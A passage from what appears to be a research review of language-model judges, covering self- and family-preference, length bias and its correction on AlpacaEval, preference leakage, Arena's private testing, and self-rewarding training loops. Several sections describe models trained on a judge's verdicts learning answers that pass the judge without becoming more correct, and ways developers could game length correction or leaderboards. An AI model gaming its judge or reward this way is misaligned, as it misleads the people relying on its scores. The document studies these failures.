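| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, MMLU | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the replacement answers accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a negative one.

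The remaining bias still matters. Most of the original rates were between 20% and 60%, so the remaining tenth is typically a few percentage points, about the size of the lift that Awuni and colleagues measured. It is also concentrated in particular models. On MMLU, the excess for Qwen 2.5 rises with model size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and then 19.3 at 72 billion. The trend is hard to dismiss, although the last figure is based on only 50 questions because larger models make fewer mistakes.

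The method may also remove some family preference from the measured bias. The replacement could come from any other model that got the question wrong, including a sibling of the judge, since the models tested include several sizes each of Qwen and Llama. If a judge favours its sibling's wrong answer as much as its own, the subtraction gives zero. A low result therefore shows that the judge doesn't favour its own text in particular, but it may still favour its family's.

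The news summaries came from a repeat of the 2024 experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both supported their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than those of other models. But GPT-5, from the same developer, decided which summaries were inferior. If GPT-5 favours models from its own family, it would have labelled only their clearly bad summaries as inferior, and GPT-4 would have been right to reject them.

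### Judges that show no bias or a negative one

Yang and colleagues found about as many judges that undervalued their own answers as judges that overvalued them. They had 20 models answer 100 prompts, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer out of 10. They then asked each model to choose between its own answer and another whose score was within a quarter of a point. The table shows how often three of the models chose their own answer in both presentation orders. The baseline is how often the model chose a given answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

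| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models had a clearly positive difference, nine had a negative one, and three were close to zero.

Subtracting the baseline corrects for judges that choose by position, but it can't remove general preferences for style and length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. In a pair of answers from outsiders, either may be the one counted, so the baseline is half the share of choices that stay the same when the order changes. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them will therefore still appear to favour itself.

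The pairing also relies solely on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini to establish that answers are equal in quality, and those scores had a correlation of just 0.66. If the two models overrate Claude's answers, Claude is right to reject them. People who sorted the answers into groups of equal quality agreed with the automatic pairing 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult cases, which is respectable but leaves room for errors that affect one model more than another. In the medical study, two later Claude models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, so Claude's negative result may not apply to other versions or subjects.

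Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, describe their judges' preferences for particular model families as minor. The judges were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which come from three of the four families that Awuni and colleagues tested. They judged feedback on short stories, some of it written by smaller models of the same families. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Awuni and colleagues' result, since a lift of a few percentage points might also be called minor. Half of the feedback from these families came from models with extra training for this task, which may have made their writing less typical of the family and weakened any preference.

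Small studies often can't establish whether a judge favours its own family. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, a 2026 paper on using AI agents to explain the inner workings of neural networks, had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 grade the same explanations. It reports no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. On the quality of the descriptions, the GPT judge gave GPT's explanations 0.48, while the Gemini judge gave them 0.58. But on task accuracy, each judge scored its own family 0.05 or 0.06 higher than the other judge did. With only two judges, differences this small could come from family preference or from ordinary disagreement.

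### Recognition, familiarity, or shared standards and errors

A judge might favour an answer from a related model because it recognises the text as its own, because the wording is familiar, or because it shares the other model's standards and mistakes. These explanations lead to different predictions.

Ansari and colleagues found that hiding the names of whoever wrote the answers, an obvious safeguard, didn't reduce the bias. They had the judges rank the same answers to 200 questions with and without their authors' names. The bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown, which suggests that the judges' recognition of their own family's answers didn't depend on names.

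A judge may still be recognising its own style, in which case it should favour its own answers much more than a sibling's. Ansari and colleagues report that the two judges in a family ranked the family's answers 1.27 places higher than unrelated judges did. They say this family preference can't be separated from self-preference, because the figure includes each model's ranking of its own answer. But the two can be roughly separated if the figure is a plain average over both judges and both answers. Let s be the advantage that a model gives its own answer over the average ranking by unrelated judges, and t the advantage that its sibling gives the same answer. Then (s + t)/2 = 1.27. The earlier figure of 1.22 compares the author with seven other judges, one of which is the sibling, so s − t/7 = 1.22. These equations give about 1.39 places for the author and 1.16 for the sibling. On average,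 then, most of the preference extends to the other model in the family, which we would not expect if it came from recognising one's own text.

Telling a judge that it wrote something changes its scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and then to score each other's selections on a seven-point scale. Selections scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt described them as the judge's own than when it attributed them to another language model. The true author made almost no difference. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's. In a second test, with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.2 points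 out of 10 but slightly lowered its feasibility score.

These results seem to conflict with the medical study, where showing names slightly weakened the bias, but the labels were different. Chae and colleagues told the judge that the work was its own, while Ansari and colleagues showed product names, which a model may not connect with itself. The lesson for evaluation is only that telling a judge it is reviewing its own work can bias the score, even when nothing in the text would.

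The best evidence for familiarity comes from Awuni and colleagues, who measured how well each judge could predict the first 400 characters of each answer. Judges typically gave the words and word fragments in answers from their own family a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for answers from unrelated models. When the researchers added this measure to the regression, the same-family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. An answer's predictability differs from judge to judge, unlike its quality, so this check could have failed to support the familiarity explanation.

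The drop doesn't prove that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Training shapes both what a model writes and what it rates highly, so a related model's answer may be predictable and highly rated for the same reason. Awuni and colleagues suggest a better test, which would vary how predictable answers are while keeping their quality the same.

Chae and colleagues came close to such a test, since every selection in their experiment used the same ready-made sentences. The models still chose differently enough for a simple classifier to identify which of the ten had made a selection 50.7% of the time. Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than the rest. After adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average advantage was 0.003 points, effectively zero. That figure excludes two judges that gave almost everything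 similar scores; including them raised the advantage to 0.18 in the same statistical model. A more flexible model of all ten judges found no significant average effect but wide differences between judges, so biases in opposite directions may be cancelling out.

Chae and colleagues read this as evidence against familiarity, arguing that a model's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. It seems at least as reasonable to read it as evidence for familiarity. Familiarity in Wataoka's sense concerns how predictable the wording is, and the experiment gave every model the same wording. If wording drives the bias, removing the differences in wording should remove the bias, and on average it did. The result counts more heavily against shared standards, because models with different tastes could have favoured their own selections and mostly didn't, though choosing story elements is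 very different from answering medical questions.

Shared errors are easier to see where there are facts to check. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's captions. One of Gemini 2.5 Pro's captions mistook pieces of wood for beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most of the judges gave it a below-average score, but Gemini gave it full marks. A model that misreads an image when writing will probably misread it again when judging. The same explanation fits Roytburg and colleagues' finding that judges often accept other models' wrong answers. Related models are likely to fail on some of the same questions, so they would accept each other's mistakes even without favouring any model's style.

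*Chain-of-Models* (2026) offers indirect evidence that judges favour their own family. It gave judges misleading cues, such as a claim that most people preferred one answer, and then had a second model check the verdict. When Qwen 2.5 72B checked its own family's verdicts, it recovered only a fraction of the lost accuracy. Comparing it with GPT-4o as the checker doesn't isolate the effect of family, because GPT-4o may simply be a better checker.

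Koyama and colleagues also examined preferences within model families. All 12 models favoured their own captions. Among four models built on Qwen, 9 of the 12 scores they gave one another were above average after adjusting for each judge's generosity and the quality of each model's captions. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can read images, favoured two of its successors. One reuses a component and some training data from LLaVA-1.5, and the other was trained partly on captions written by a later model in the line. Common ancestry would produce this pattern, but the results don't show whether the cause is familiar wording or shared standards, since training data passes on both.

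GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other's captions, although they come from different companies. Neither company has disclosed enough about its training data to show why. If one model learned from the other's outputs, or both learned from the same source, a judge from another developer may still not be independent of the model it scores.

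## Benchmarks and leaderboards graded by language models

The AlpacaEval leaderboard gives every candidate model and a baseline model the same 805 prompts, chosen to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. For each prompt, a judge model reads both answers in random order and outputs the probability that it prefers the candidate's. The average probability is the candidate's win rate, which determines its rank. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge.

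### The correction for length

The judge favoured long answers. GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.3% against its own ordinary answers when Dubois and colleagues told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when they told it to be concise, a difference of 313 rating points from changing one sentence in the prompt.

To remove this effect, they fitted the judge's preferences with a regression:

P(judge prefers the candidate) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γ)

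The logistic function has the same S-shape as the Elo formula. θ is the candidate's strength relative to the baseline. d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length affects this candidate's results. The tanh function reduces the effect of each further increase in length. γ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and ψ adjusts its effect for the candidate. Setting d to zero and averaging over all the prompts gives the corrected win rate, which estimates how the candidate would have scored if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

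The correction reduced the effect of the two instructions from 313 points to 68. On the March 2024 leaderboard, it moved an older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers up 20 places and several open models that wrote long ones down eight. Dubois and colleagues think developers of open models may have been exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers.

A developer could exploit AlpacaEval's length correction by cutting all but the model's good answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the poor results to length. Doing this raised GPT-4's score from 3.7% to 25.9%, and penalizing large values of the length coefficient φ lowered it only to 12.2%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) adds that the regression needs both long and short answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them.

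Length bias is comparatively easy to remove because length varies from one answer to the next, whereas a model's relationship to the judge is the same in all 805 comparisons.

### Where a shared lineage enters

The baseline, the judge and the candidate's training data can all come from one developer. AlpacaEval compared every candidate's answers with the judge's own. Suppose the judge's self-preference is worth 35 rating points. An unrelated model as good as the baseline will then score 45% instead of 50%. An equally good sibling of the judge that benefits from the same bias will score 50% and so appear better than the unrelated model.

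Dubois and colleagues also had three different judges compare four models with the same baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Each row of the table gives one judge's win rates for the four:

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

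All three judges produced the same order, but the win rates differ widely. Mistral Large trails the baseline by 162 points when Claude is the judge and by 31 when it judges itself. Self-preference explains only part of this gap, because Mistral gave every candidate higher scores. It scored its own answers 15 percentage points higher than the other two judges did on average, and the other candidates' answers 6 to 11 points higher.

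These models are now obsolete, but newer benchmarks can have the same overlap of roles. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 models on conversations about subjects such as grief and loneliness. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main judge, and it also wrote the scenarios for four of the seven subjects and proposed new qualities to score.

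A panel of judges from five model families rescored a sample of the conversations. Scores varied about fifteen times as much between judges as between two runs of the same judge, so repeating a judgment reveals almost nothing about that judge's bias. Huang and colleagues defend relying on models on the grounds that human raters agree only weakly on such conversations, with a correlation of about 0.45. That is a real difficulty, but agreement among five language models can't reveal a preference that all five share. On one set of human conversations, the scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.40.

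### Preference leakage

A candidate can also resemble the judge because it was trained on text the judge wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title term for the extra credit that a judge gives a model trained on data from the judge or a related model.

In one study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Researchers then trained copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The small models had no earlier chat training, because such training could have given them another model's style. These "students" competed in pairs on the prompts from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, and the large models that had taught each pair judged the answers.

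The preference leakage score simplifies to (a − b)/(a + b), averaged over the two students, where a is a student's win rate when its own teacher judges and b is its win rate when the rival's teacher judges the same answers. Because the score compares different judges on the same student, a teacher can't raise it just by producing better students. If the students are equally good and the judges equally biased, a score of 23.6% means that each student wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the rival's teacher does. The table gives averages over the two benchmarks.

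| Student | GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | −0.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 27.9% | 1.7% | 21.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage occurs in most pairs, but all four high scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may grade similarly, or their students may produce similar answers. A score near zero shows only that the two judges agree about the students, so both could still be biased in the same direction.

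Using Mistral students taught by GPT-4o and Gemini, they next varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data:

| Relationship between data source and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source was itself trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Source was itself trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
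| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The bias remained almost as strong when one model was trained on the judge's answers and a second model was trained on the first model's answers. A developer could therefore train a model on a dataset that carries a judge's preferences without knowing where the dataset's style came from. The effect for models of the same series is close to the family preference of 6.7 percentage points that Awuni and colleagues measured. The low score for older series may partly reflect weaker judges.

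Leakage was highest when students were trained to copy the teacher's answers. Students trained on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers had a leakage score of only 5.2%, and those that just saw a few of the teacher's answers in the prompt scored −2.7%. When Li and colleagues mixed the teacher's answers with other data, leakage grew with the teacher's share, with no clear threshold.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, although a small trained classifier could tell three students apart 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, while removing the formatting cut it to 9.8% and changing the wording cut it to 11.2%. So the judge's scores seem to depend on habits of presentation that it doesn't identify as its own.

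None of this shows which judge people would agree with. Li and colleagues addressed that question using pairs of answers that people had already compared. One answer in each pair came from a model they class as a student of GPT-4. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 wrongly chose the student's 17.8 percentage points more often than it made the opposite mistake. Calibration on separate labelled data reduced the difference to 7.3 points. This is better evidence of undeserved credit, but without an unrelated judge's errors on the same pairs for comparison, the difference could reflect a preference that most judges share.

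Three Vicuna models, classed as GPT-4's students, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on Arena, where people vote. GPT-4 Turbo ranked one place higher. With so few models, differences this small could easily be chance, so they are thin evidence of rating inflation on real leaderboards.

### Programs that could not run

Computer code allows a stricter test, because a program's results don't depend on anyone's taste. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, November 2026) repeated an evaluation of three versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on 421 programming problems. The first was the original model, the second had further training with rewards for passing tests, and the third had further training with rewards from a language-model judge. The judge in the evaluation was Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger model of the same family, which read the programs without running them.

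In the first run, almost every program was valid Python. In the second, on different hardware, about two thirds of the programs from both trained versions were invalid. The three right-hand columns of the table come from the second run, and a problem counts as solved in those columns if at least one of 128 attempts succeeded.

| Version | Invalid programs, first run | Invalid programs, second run | Solved according to the judge | Solved according to the judge, valid programs only | Solved according to tests |
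|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.39% | 0.40% | 97.15% | 97.15% | 44.18% |
| Trained on test results | 0.42% | 63.04% | 95.25% | 66.27% | 30.17% |
| Trained on a judge's verdicts | 0.42% | 66.90% | 96.44% | 66.51% | 28.27% |

At 32 attempts per problem, where the two runs can be compared directly, the judge's score for the version trained on verdicts fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%, although that version's share of invalid programs had risen by 66 percentage points.

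None of the 70,239 invalid programs passed when run against the tests. The tests scored the version trained on verdicts 16 points below the original, while the judge scored it 0.7 points below. Most of the faults were unmatched closing brackets. The judge may have treated these as typos in otherwise sensible code, but Python can't run a program that contains one.

The judge accepted 60.56% of that version's invalid programs (its false-positive rate). The scoring rule then hid most of these mistakes. The reported rates imply that, on single attempts, the judge approved 68% of that version's programs and 84% of the original's, a difference that would be easy to notice. With 128 attempts, one mistaken approval is enough for a problem to count as solved. Even a judge that accepted only 5% of wrong programs would approve at least one out of 128 wrong ones 99.9% of the time, if its mistakes were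 independent.

Fetanat couldn't determine why the programs broke, though a fault in loading the trained versions is possible. Both trained versions broke, including the one that never learned from a judge, so the study isn't evidence that a model learned to fool its judge. It also doesn't show that Qwen was lenient because the programs came from its own family, since no judge from another family graded them.

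The tests were flawed too. Many problems didn't state the function name that the tests required, so correct programs could fail. When Fetanat supplied the names and generated new answers, the original model's score on those problems rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. Much of the gap between 97% and 44% in the table therefore comes from the tests, not the judge. The flaw affected all three versions, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the scores.

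### Human votes and the level of Arena's scale

For answers that a program can't check, the usual outside reference is the human vote on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena). The overall level of its ratings is arbitrary, as with any other ratings. Arena multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". To compare scores over time, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixes Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 and measures other models relative to it.

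That choice sets only the level of the scores. The votes connect the scores to something outside a developer's lineage, but both the voters and their questions change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If Mixtral is worse than its rivals in those languages, their ratings will rise even though no model has changed.

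People also share some of the judges' preferences. When Arena corrected its votes for length and style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. A judge may agree with Arena's voters partly because both favor long, well-formatted answers.

Even LMArena, which ranks models by votes, uses a language model to sort prompts into categories. It chose DeepSeek V3 for this after testing candidates against labels from four other models, including DeepSeek R1. The sorting doesn't affect which model wins a vote, but it does affect which votes count in a category's ranking.

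### Private tests and unequal access

Singh and colleagues examined two million Arena contests involving 243 models and argued that a few large companies had advantages that distorted the ranking. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

Singh and colleagues' best-known finding is that companies could privately test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous names, see the scores, and publish only the best one. They counted 27 such variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. To measure the effect, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

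Access to data was uneven too. "The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for a model from the small company Reka.

Arena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that the scores of the identical copies were within their margins of error. It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for the open models' share, which it put at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' own estimates for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. The 8.8% covers only the fully open-source models.

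The larger disagreement is about how much private testing can raise a score. Singh and colleagues' simulations don't help much, because they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place in the paper and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulated spread between variants was arbitrary, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

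Arena's figure looks about right for the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical variants would on average be rated about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the best of 27 would be rated about 22 points too high. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model beats the twentieth only 58% of the time, a lead of 56 points, so 22 points could be worth about seven places near the top of the list.

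Unlike Leela Zero's chart, Arena keeps testing a model after promoting it, so the effect of early luck on its score shrinks. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If Arena keeps the early votes in the fit, 2,000 new votes would reduce an error of 22 points to about 7. Companies may still test several variants and withdraw the weaker ones.

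Hays and colleagues propose another remedy, aimed at companies that publish several near-copies of a model. Each company would rank its own models in advance. If the votes put a model above one that its company had ranked higher, both would get the lower of the two scores. A copy that scores well by luck would then help only if the company had ranked it first, so entering several copies would be no better than entering one model.

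New votes don't remove a gain that comes from choosing the variant Arena's voters like best. Arena regards this gain as a real improvement, and for its voters it is. Whether it is also an improvement for other users depends on how much their tastes and questions resemble the voters'.

### What agreement in rank order leaves open

Model-graded rankings agree closely with Arena's. In 2024, AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models had a rank correlation of 0.94 with Arena's, and correcting for length raised it to 0.98. Li and colleagues cite 0.967 for Arena-Hard.

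A high rank correlation across a wide range of models is compatible with a large bias towards one of them. Rank correlation is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. With 38 models, a correlation of 0.98 means that D is about 183, a typical difference of about two places. But if a judge moved one favoured model up 13 places and left the others in order, D would be 13² + 13 = 182, and the correlation would still be 0.98.

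Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the scores. Doubling every gap between models, or adding ten points to every score, leaves the ranks unchanged. The three judges in Dubois and colleagues' table rank the models in the same order, yet their win rates for Mistral Large range from 28.2% to 45.5%. A leaderboard can therefore match Arena's order and still greatly exaggerate how much a new model has improved.

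An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows why this matters. They trained three versions of a Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data and had GPT-4o compare their answers on Arena-Hard with those of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain of about 204 rating points, while the score on MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues call this overfitting to Arena. But MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model can get better at answering Arena's prompts without knowing more facts, so the MMLU result shows that the gain was narrow but doesn't show that it was false.

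Arena objected that no person had voted on these answers, so the experiment provided no evidence about Arena scores. Singh and colleagues had relied on Arena-Hard's correlation with human rankings, which they give as 98.6%. That correlation describes the order of a set of existing models and doesn't guarantee that people would see a 204-point gain in a model newly trained on Arena data, particularly if the data included answers by models related to the judge. Entering the three versions on Arena and counting the votes would have shown whether they did.

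## Training a model against its own verdicts

A judge's verdicts can also serve as training data. In the simplest version, a model answers a question several times, scores its own answers without an answer key, and is then trained to produce answers like the ones it scored highly. The updated model repeats the process with new questions. A scoring mistake therefore affects what the model learns to write as well as the reported score.

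Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four answers to each. It scored every answer out of 5 three times, and the answers with the highest and lowest average scores were paired. Training on these pairs raised the probability of the higher-scoring answer relative to the lower-scoring one.

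| | Human examples only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate (GPT-4 judges) | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 (GPT-4 judges) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K, maths with an answer key | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| MMLU, multiple choice with an answer key | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |

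Both scores GPT-4 assigned rose, while the two based on answer keys stayed flat or fell. The model's answers grew to 2.3 times their original length. The gain on AlpacaEval equals about 147 rating points, but GPT-4 Turbo had gained about 102 points on the same benchmark when Dubois and colleagues simply told it to answer in more detail. Length could account for much of the improvement.

In a blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, three of the researchers preferred the later models, whose lead over a model trained only on human-written answers grew with each round. The test was small, and people tend to like longer answers too. Yuan and colleagues left open whether the model was learning to exploit its own judging.

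### An answer key the judge never sees

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a similar loop, mainly with Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with known answers. In each round the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them right or wrong. It then trained on pairs of answers, one it had accepted and one it had rejected. Zhou kept the answer key out of the training and the judge's prompt, and used it only to measure accuracy on 1,319 separate test questions.

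Zhou also switched off the model's reasoning mode and made it reply in a compact format, which kept its accuracy low. Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer, five-round runs, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

Zhou had the original, untrained model judge all the answers to a sample of 128 test questions. It passed 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the judge had not simply become more lenient. The new wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

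In a control experiment, the model trained on the same data with the same algorithm, but an answer key instead of the judge decided which answers to reward. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. The inflation therefore came from using the judge's verdicts as rewards, not from the training method itself. A gain of only 3 points suggests that the setup left little room for accuracy to improve, even with perfect feedback. This makes the flat accuracy under the judge's rewards weak evidence about whether a model can learn from its own verdicts.

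The result is common but does not occur in every run. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of five runs, but not in the other two. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of the five.

### Where the extra passes came from

Let a be the model's accuracy, T the share of right answers that the judge passes (its true-positive rate) and F the share of wrong answers that it passes (its false-positive rate). Right answers make up a share a of the total and wrong answers make up the rest, so

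pass rate = a × T + (1 − a) × F

Before training, Zhou's figures give 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, which matches the measured pass rate. After training, in the run for which Zhou gives a full breakdown, the judge passed 0.965 of right answers (T) and 0.906 of wrong ones (F). It already passed nearly all right answers before training, so almost all of the rise in the pass rate came from wrong answers.

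The difference T − F measures how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones. It fell from 0.313 to 0.059, so by the end a pass gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct.

Subtracting a from both sides of the equation gives the gap between the judge's score and the truth:

gap = (1 − a) × F − a × (1 − T)

F can't exceed 1, and the last term can only reduce the gap, so the gap is at most 1 − a. The table compares this limit, calculated from accuracy before training, with the gaps Zhou measured after training.

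| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Measured gap | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, maths, compact format | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, maths, compact format | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, maths, with written reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

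No judge could break the bound, since a pass rate can't exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. In the experiments, accuracy barely changed, so accuracy before training gave a usable bound in advance. The gap came close to that bound when accuracy was low. If training lowered accuracy, the gap could exceed the bound calculated at the start.

An unreliable judge can still produce a small gap. With written reasoning, the judge still passed 54% of wrong answers, but the gap was small because only about one answer in six was wrong. A developer who checked the judge's pass rate on easy questions would see a nearly correct score and could then rely on it for hard questions, where most answers are wrong.

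One objection to the main experiment is that it handicapped the model. Qwen3 4B can solve 93% of these questions when it works them out, so its 20% accuracy was artificially low. Zhou therefore tested programming problems that were hard for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, even with full reasoning. The smaller model wrote 16 programs for each problem, then acted as judge and chose among them. With one program per problem, the share of programs the judge passed was 20 points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When the judge could choose from all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

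This happened without any training, because choosing the highest-scoring of many answers also favours the judge's mistakes. Rewriting a prompt can have the same effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system whose new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's pass rate for explaining its decisions rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but it was no more precise at identifying defects.

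### Why a mixed panel did not help

Since a judge tends to favour its own writing, one possible remedy is to use judges from other families. Zhou had several other models judge the 4B model's answers, including a panel that passed an answer only if Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B all accepted it. None of the other judges had taken part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed before training | After training |
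|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Unanimous panel of three | 43.8% | 55.2% |

These figures come from the panel's best run. Across three runs, it passed an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training. Even in the best run, it passed only 64% of the right answers, so it barely distinguished them from wrong ones.

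Even before training, the panel was much weaker than three independent judges would have been. Independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would have unanimously accepted 24% of the wrong answers, but the panel unanimously accepted 44%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, cites a similar result in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

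Shared errors matter more when a model trains against the judges. Suppose that half of wrong answers look plausible, and that each of three judges passes 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge passes 50% of wrong answers overall, so if their errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of them. But because the same answers mislead all three, they all accept 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, that figure rises to 73%, and a majority vote would pass 97%. Zhou proves more generally that if every judge is more likely to pass an answer the more plausible it looks, then so is any panel whose verdict never changes from pass to fail when one more judge votes to accept.

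When the panel's verdict was used as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges passed rose from 41% to 73% on the 128-question sample. Qwen3 14B, which had no part in the reward, went from passing 56% of wrong answers to passing 85%. Accuracy did not change.

A frozen judge from another developer is outside the lineage, but it isn't an anchor if its verdict depends on how convincing an answer looks, because training can make answers more convincing without making them correct. An answer key gives the same result however the answer is presented. Similarly, the adversary that trained against a frozen copy of KataGo beat KataGo but lost to a novice. Once a system has trained against a particular opponent or judge, its score against that opponent or judge no longer reliably measures its general ability.

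### Making the judge answer first

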